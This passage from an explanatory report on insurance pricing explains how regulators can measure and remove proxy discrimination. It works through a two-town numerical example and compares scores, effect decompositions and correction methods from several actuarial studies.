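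The insurer does need to check that total premiums match total expected losses. Suppose being in group 1 adds $200 to a driver's expected loss in town A but $400 in town B. Average losses are $440 in town A and $780 in town B, or $610 overall. The discrimination-free prices are $490 and $680, which bring in only $585 per driver. The insurer can add $25 to every price or raise group 1's weight from 45% to about 53%. Neither change brings back a proxy effect, because the added amount or the new weight is the same for every customer.

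### When the data contain no comparable drivers

Averaging requires predicting each customer's loss as if they belonged to each group, even groups with no similar customers. In the earlier example with addresses and cars, group 1 consists of city drivers with old cars and country drivers with new ones. Its members cost $600 each, and everyone else costs $400. The claims data contain no group 0 city drivers with old cars, so the model's prediction for such a driver is a guess.

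If the model attributes the extra $200 to group membership, it predicts $400 for that imaginary driver, and everyone pays $500 after averaging. If it attributes the $200 to the combination of address and car, it predicts $600 regardless of group, and the prices stay at $600 and $400. Both models fit the claims equally well. The more accurately the permitted variables identify a group, the more the correction depends on such guesses. Learned models with hundreds of inputs are the most likely to have this problem.

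Huang describes work by the statistician Giles Hooker showing that someone can make a discriminatory model pass an audit based on partial dependence plots by changing its predictions only for combinations of features that no real customer has. An insurer that wanted to keep its old prices could likewise choose predictions for nonexistent drivers that justify those prices. A supervisor should therefore ask how many real customers from each group resemble the customers whose prices are in question.

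### Scoring a whole set of prices

Lindholm and colleagues measure how far an insurer's prices are from the nearest prices that avoid proxy discrimination. They count a price as free of it if it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the group-specific expected losses, with weights that are the same for every customer and add up to no more than one. The score is

PD = (smallest average squared distance from such a price) / (variance of the insurer's prices)

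The score runs from 0 to 1. In the two towns, the prices of $440 and $640 have a variance of 100² = 10,000. The nearest acceptable prices are $490 and $590, each $50 away, so the score is 50² / 10,000 = 0.25. The score is 0 if only town affects losses, and 1 if only group does, because acceptable prices then can't differ between the towns. An insurer that widened the price difference from $200 to $300, charging $390 and $690, would score 0.44, although no claims data support the extra $100.

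The score misses proxy effects that shrink a justified difference in price. Where group 1 lives mostly in the cheaper town, the unawareness price is $540 in both towns, because the mix of residents hides the real difference between them. The score is 0 because a flat price counts as acceptable. Lindholm and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, but with it a low score doesn't rule out a proxy effect.

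The test of the measure used about 165,000 policy-years of car insurance from around 2000. The insurer recorded ethnicity to monitor who was buying its policies but did not use it to set prices. One of the five ethnic groups made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the others made 23 to 26. Prices from a neural network that did not use ethnicity scored 0.0028 on the measure, so the proxy effect accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in those prices.

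To judge whether that score was large, Lindholm and colleagues altered the model. Raising the claim frequency of the most costly group by 5.5% roughly doubled the score, and lowering it by 11% cut the score by almost two-thirds. They concluded that the proxy effect was large enough to matter in practice. The score is small because age and vehicle cause most of the variation in prices, which makes the denominator large.

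For some customers, the unawareness price exceeded the nearest acceptable price by up to 0.06 expected claims a year, in a portfolio that averaged 0.25. Many of them shared one value of a rating variable whose name the insurer withheld. That value applied to 17% of the most costly ethnic group and to less than 2% of each of the others. A supervisor who looked only at the portfolio score would have missed these customers.

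Switching to discrimination-free prices brought the score to 0, but ethnic groups still paid different prices on average. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 5.3% of the variation in prices, down from 6.4%.

### Splitting a price change into direct and proxy effects

Abootalebi and colleagues ask how much of a price change comes from each of the two routes by which a permitted variable affects the unawareness price. They write the price with two separate inputs:

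ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x′), summed over every value of d

The first input to ν, x, determines the expected losses, and the second, x′, determines the group shares. When both describe the same customer, ν equals the unawareness price. Changing x from town A to town B while leaving x′ at town A raises the price from $440 to $540, and this $100 increase is the direct effect. Changing x′ to town B as well raises the price to $640, and this second $100 increase is the proxy effect.

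When the group's extra cost varies by town, the split between direct and proxy effects depends on which input changes first. In the example where group 1 adds $200 in town A and $400 in town B, the price rises by $340. Changing the expected losses first gives a direct effect of $140 and a proxy effect of $200, while changing the group shares first gives $240 and $100. Abootalebi and colleagues avoid an arbitrary order by moving both inputs gradually from one profile to the other and adding up the small changes. If each input moves in equal steps, the direct effect is $190 and the proxy effect is $150.

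They applied the method to gender in two insurance portfolios. One is the public set of 100,000 motor policies, where women cost about 33% less than otherwise similar men. Gender was therefore very useful for predicting cost, but age predicted gender so weakly that the proxy effect stayed far below the direct effect at every age. When they redrew the genders at random so that age predicted gender ten times as strongly, the proxy effect of age also became about ten times larger.

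The other portfolio has about 172,600 European policies and eleven categorical rating variables whose meanings are disguised. Women made 7.7% more claims than comparable men. Abootalebi and colleagues changed one variable at a time for each of 1,000 customers. The typical change moved the price by 9.6% of the average premium through the direct route and by 0.24% through the proxy route. On an average premium of $600, those changes would be about $58 and $1.40. Only one change in twenty had a proxy effect above 1.1%.

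These effects are weak but systematic. For instance, one value of the most influential variable was associated with both fewer claims and being a woman, so it lowered the price directly and raised it slightly by proxy. Abootalebi and colleagues point out that finding small effects is useful because it can spare an insurer an expensive change to its pricing. They also warn against applying the result to other portfolios or characteristics, and the results for ethnicity in Lindholm and colleagues' data support that caution.

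The method describes an unawareness price that the analyst rebuilds from a loss model and a model of group membership. If the insurer's actual prices differ from the rebuilt price, the split does not describe what customers pay.

### Finding the customers who overpay

Côté and colleagues give the result in dollars per policyholder. They call the discrimination-free price the "aware" premium, because the insurer fits it with knowledge of the characteristic, and they define

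proxy vulnerability = unaware premium − aware premium

This is −$50 for a driver in town A and +$50 for a driver in town B. When group 1 lives mostly in the cheaper town, it is +$50 in A and −$50 in B, so it detects the hidden effect that the portfolio score misses.

In the Québec car insurance data, where credit score stood in for the protected characteristic, average proxy vulnerability was close to zero. Côté and colleagues then used a decision tree to sort customers by how much they overpaid. The most exposed segment, 1.6% of the total, consisted of drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. They typically overpaid by $70, compared with average losses of $540. In the test data, 82% of this segment had poor credit scores. The other 18% had good scores but overpaid by $63 on average because they resembled people with poor credit.

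Any measured vulnerability is partly noise because it is a difference between two fitted models. Côté and colleagues reduce the noise by training the unaware model on the fuller model's predictions instead of on raw claims, but they do not estimate how much remains. A supervisor should be wary of small vulnerabilities measured in small segments.

The toolbox also has a check for prices that an insurer already charges. If a price lies between the two groups' expected losses, it implies a weight on group 1:

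implied weight = (price − μ(x, 0)) / (μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0))

Prices of $440 and $640 imply weights of 20% and 70%, which are group 1's shares of the two towns. Prices of $490 and $590 imply a weight of 45% in both towns. The prices that equalize the two groups' loss ratios, $292 and $788, imply weights of −54% and 144%. No mix of customers could produce a weight below 0% or above 100%, so such weights suggest that the insurer is using town to target a group.

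### What a supervisor would have to ask for

The three measures need overlapping information, and an insurer could prepare most of it once.

| Measure | What it gives | What the insurer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based score | One number for a portfolio or segment | Every customer's price, and a predicted loss for that customer under each group |
| Direct and proxy effects | A split of the price change when one variable changes | A loss model that includes group, and a model that predicts group from the permitted variables |
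| Proxy vulnerability | Dollars over or under for each customer | The unaware and aware premiums for each customer, and the features that define segments |

All three need protected data, because fitting a loss model that includes group requires knowing or estimating the group of at least some policyholders. The supervisor needs the data again to find out which groups the overcharged customers belong to.

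The insurer does not need to know every customer's protected group. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that takes only the permitted variables as input and predicts a loss for each group. It also learns to predict customers' groups where these are not recorded, so those customers' claims still help to train it. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's group was known. When many groups were missing, it did much better than a network trained only on customers with known groups. Missing data may be harder to handle in practice than in the simulation. Alternatively, the insurer can leave the fitting and averaging to a trusted third party, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

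The supervisor should also ask who built the loss model. Côté and colleagues note that using the insurer's own technical prices as the benchmark lets the measure benefit from actuarial review, but can also hide any bias in those prices. Having the supervisor or an outside analyst fit a model directly to the claims avoids this problem, but requires access to the data.

### Constraints during training

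An insurer can train the model under a rule about its prices instead of averaging afterwards. The usual rule, demographic parity, requires the groups to pay the same on average. In the two-town example, only a price of $540 in both towns satisfies it, so the rule has the same effect as deleting the variable. A weaker rule, that the groups must pay the same within each town, has no effect because the prices of $440 and $640 already comply.

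With more variables, the parity constraint has a less obvious consequence. The most accurate price that gives two groups equal averages is

price = μ(x) − λ × (P(1 | x) − P(1))

where P(1) is group 1's share of all customers and λ is a number just large enough to equalize the averages. The formula takes the unawareness price and subtracts an amount that depends on how likely the customer is to belong to group 1. In the two towns λ is $400, which adds $100 in town A and subtracts $100 in town B. If group 1 also preferred red cars, and color had nothing to do with claims, a model trained this way would give a discount for red cars. The constraint therefore makes the model use permitted variables as stand-ins for group, in the direction that favors the group with higher prices.

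Boonen and colleagues compared methods that change the data before training, constrain the model during it, or adjust the predictions afterwards, with gender as the protected characteristic. Boosted trees predicted losses more accurately than GLMs but had larger disparities. No method was best on every measure, and the one that best equalized the groups was not the best at treating similar customers alike. They then combined several models, searched for mixtures in which no measure could improve without another getting worse, and used a ranking method to pick a balanced one. That mixture was a better compromise than any single model, but a regulator who valued one measure above the others could reasonably pick a different one.

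### Adjusting prices afterwards

An insurer can also leave the model alone and adjust its prices for each group. The simplest version would add about $45 to every group 0 driver's price and take about $56 off every group 1 driver's, so that both groups pay $540 on average. Optimal transport matches the whole range of prices, not just the average. A customer whose price is higher than 30% of prices in their own group moves to the price that is higher than 30% of a set of prices common to both groups.

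Côté and colleagues calculated five premiums for the Québec portfolio, including one adjusted by optimal transport. The table compares the two credit groups' prices and loss ratios, using the same distance measure that produced the earlier $117 and $63 price gaps.

| Premium | Treatment of credit score | Distance in price | Distance in loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Charges for it | $117 | 0.04 |
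| Unaware | Leaves it out | $63 | 0.28 |
| Aware | Averages over it | $50 | 0.34 |
| Hyperaware | Uses permitted variables to bring prices closer | $50 | 0.39 |
| Corrective | Uses the score itself to equalize prices | $1 | 0.60 |

Averaging removed about a fifth of the price difference that remained after the insurer dropped credit score. The hyperaware premium, which uses the permitted variables as proxies in the opposite direction, did no better on price and moved the loss ratios further apart. Only the corrective premium nearly eliminated the difference, by charging people with good credit more than their expected losses to fund large discounts for people with poor credit. In the most exposed segment, the average price would fall by $111 from a best estimate of $538. Côté and colleagues suggest that a public scheme could reimburse insurers for such discounts, so that other customers would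 not have to pay for them.

### The objection that the correction itself uses race

Every correction here requires someone to process data on the protected characteristic, but the corrections use it at different stages. Under the averaging method, the insurer uses race to fit the model, then removes it before setting a price. The insurer can therefore quote a price without knowing the customer's race, and two neighbors with the same features pay the same whatever their race.

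A strict reader of a ban could still object that drivers in town A pay $50 more because of a calculation that involved race. The best reply is that the $440 price also depended on race, through the mix of residents, and the insurer must measure that influence to remove it. The method does not always help the group that the law protects. If group 1 cost less to insure than its neighbors, removing the proxy effect would take away part of the discount its members now get. Before requiring the method, supervisors would have to settle the legal question of whether a ban covers fitting a model as well as setting a price.

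The objection is much stronger against adjusting prices afterwards. Two neighbors who differ only in group would pay prices about $101 apart, and the insurer would have to know or guess each customer's group to quote a price. Lindholm and colleagues describe optimal transport as a form of direct discrimination for this reason. Where the law bans pricing by race, a supervisor can use such prices as a benchmark, but an insurer could not file them as rates.

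### Accuracy lost

In the two towns, the averaging method sets each price $50 away from the town's average loss, which adds 50² = 2,500 to the mean squared error. If one driver's annual losses have a standard deviation of $3,400, that error is already about 11.6 million, so the increase is about 0.02%. Flat prices would add 10,000, or less than 0.1%. By this measure, both corrections appear to reduce accuracy very little, as does discarding town altogether.

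The measure is misleading because most of the error is luck, which no model can predict. A competitor charging $440 in town A would see a $50 opportunity. Fei Huang's work on the effects of fairness rules points the same way. In slides presented at the All Actuaries Summit (2024), a 0.5% loss of accuracy reduced both profit and consumer welfare by 5%. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports a more recent estimate, in which a loss of under 1% cut profit by 3% to more than 4% and left some consumers better off and others worse off. The 2024 figures come from simulated customers, and Huang took their willingness to switch insurers from earlier studies, so the percentages matter less than the finding that small prediction errors can be expensive.

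The cost also depends on whether competitors have to make the same correction. Even if they do, an insurer with 20% of its customers in group 1 would charge $440 and $540, while one with 45% would charge $490 and $590 for the same drivers in the same towns. If a supervisor prescribed one set of weights for the whole state, the insurer with more group 1 customers would need to add a flat amount to every price to cover its costs, and it would still be at a disadvantage.

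### Fair costs and unfair prices

All of these corrections apply to the predicted cost of claims. Some insurers also predict how likely each customer is to shop around and charge more to those who are unlikely to, a practice known as price optimization. Many US states have banned it in personal insurance since 2015, and since January 2022 the United Kingdom has barred home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than new ones.

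Suppose the insurer in the two towns starts from the corrected costs of $490 and $590. It finds that drivers in town B compare fewer quotes, so it adds $150 there and $50 in town A. The prices become $540 and $740, which brings the difference between the towns back to $200. The cost model has no proxy effect, but most of group 1 pays the extra $100. According to Huang's slides, many customers who are less likely to shop around have low incomes or belong to minorities.

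Huang's research on French motor policies treated gender as the protected characteristic and examined prices separately from markups, the amounts by which prices exceed expected costs. In the 2024 version, women paid less than men on average but had higher markups. Constraints on the cost model narrowed the price gap but widened the markup gap, and forcing average prices to be equal made the markup gap large. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026), which uses two French datasets, reports in its abstract the same conflict between equalizing prices and equalizing markups.

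This is another form of the earlier conflict between equal prices and equal loss ratios. If both groups in the two towns paid $700 on average, the insurer would earn $273 on each group 0 driver and $22 on each group 1 driver, because group 1 drivers cost $251 more each to insure. A supervisor has to choose whether to equalize prices, equalize loss ratios, or do neither and look only for proxy effects.

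Banning price optimization can help or hurt consumers, depending on how much insurers compete. In Huang's simulation of a market with a single insurer, a ban reduced both profit and consumer welfare. When competition was assumed, a ban made both men and women better off. Personal insurance markets usually have many sellers, which makes the competitive result more likely, but customers who rarely compare prices give each insurer some monopoly power.

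The Actuary's *Ensuring Fairness in Insurance Pricing* notes that it remains unsettled whether fairness rules should apply to the cost model, the final price or both. A supervisor who has to choose one should test the final price, because that is what customers pay. The sensitivity-based score and the implied weight can both be calculated for any set of prices, whatever process produced them. In the price optimization example, the cost model scores 0, but the final prices of $540 and $740 score 0.25, the same as the original prices of $440 and $640.
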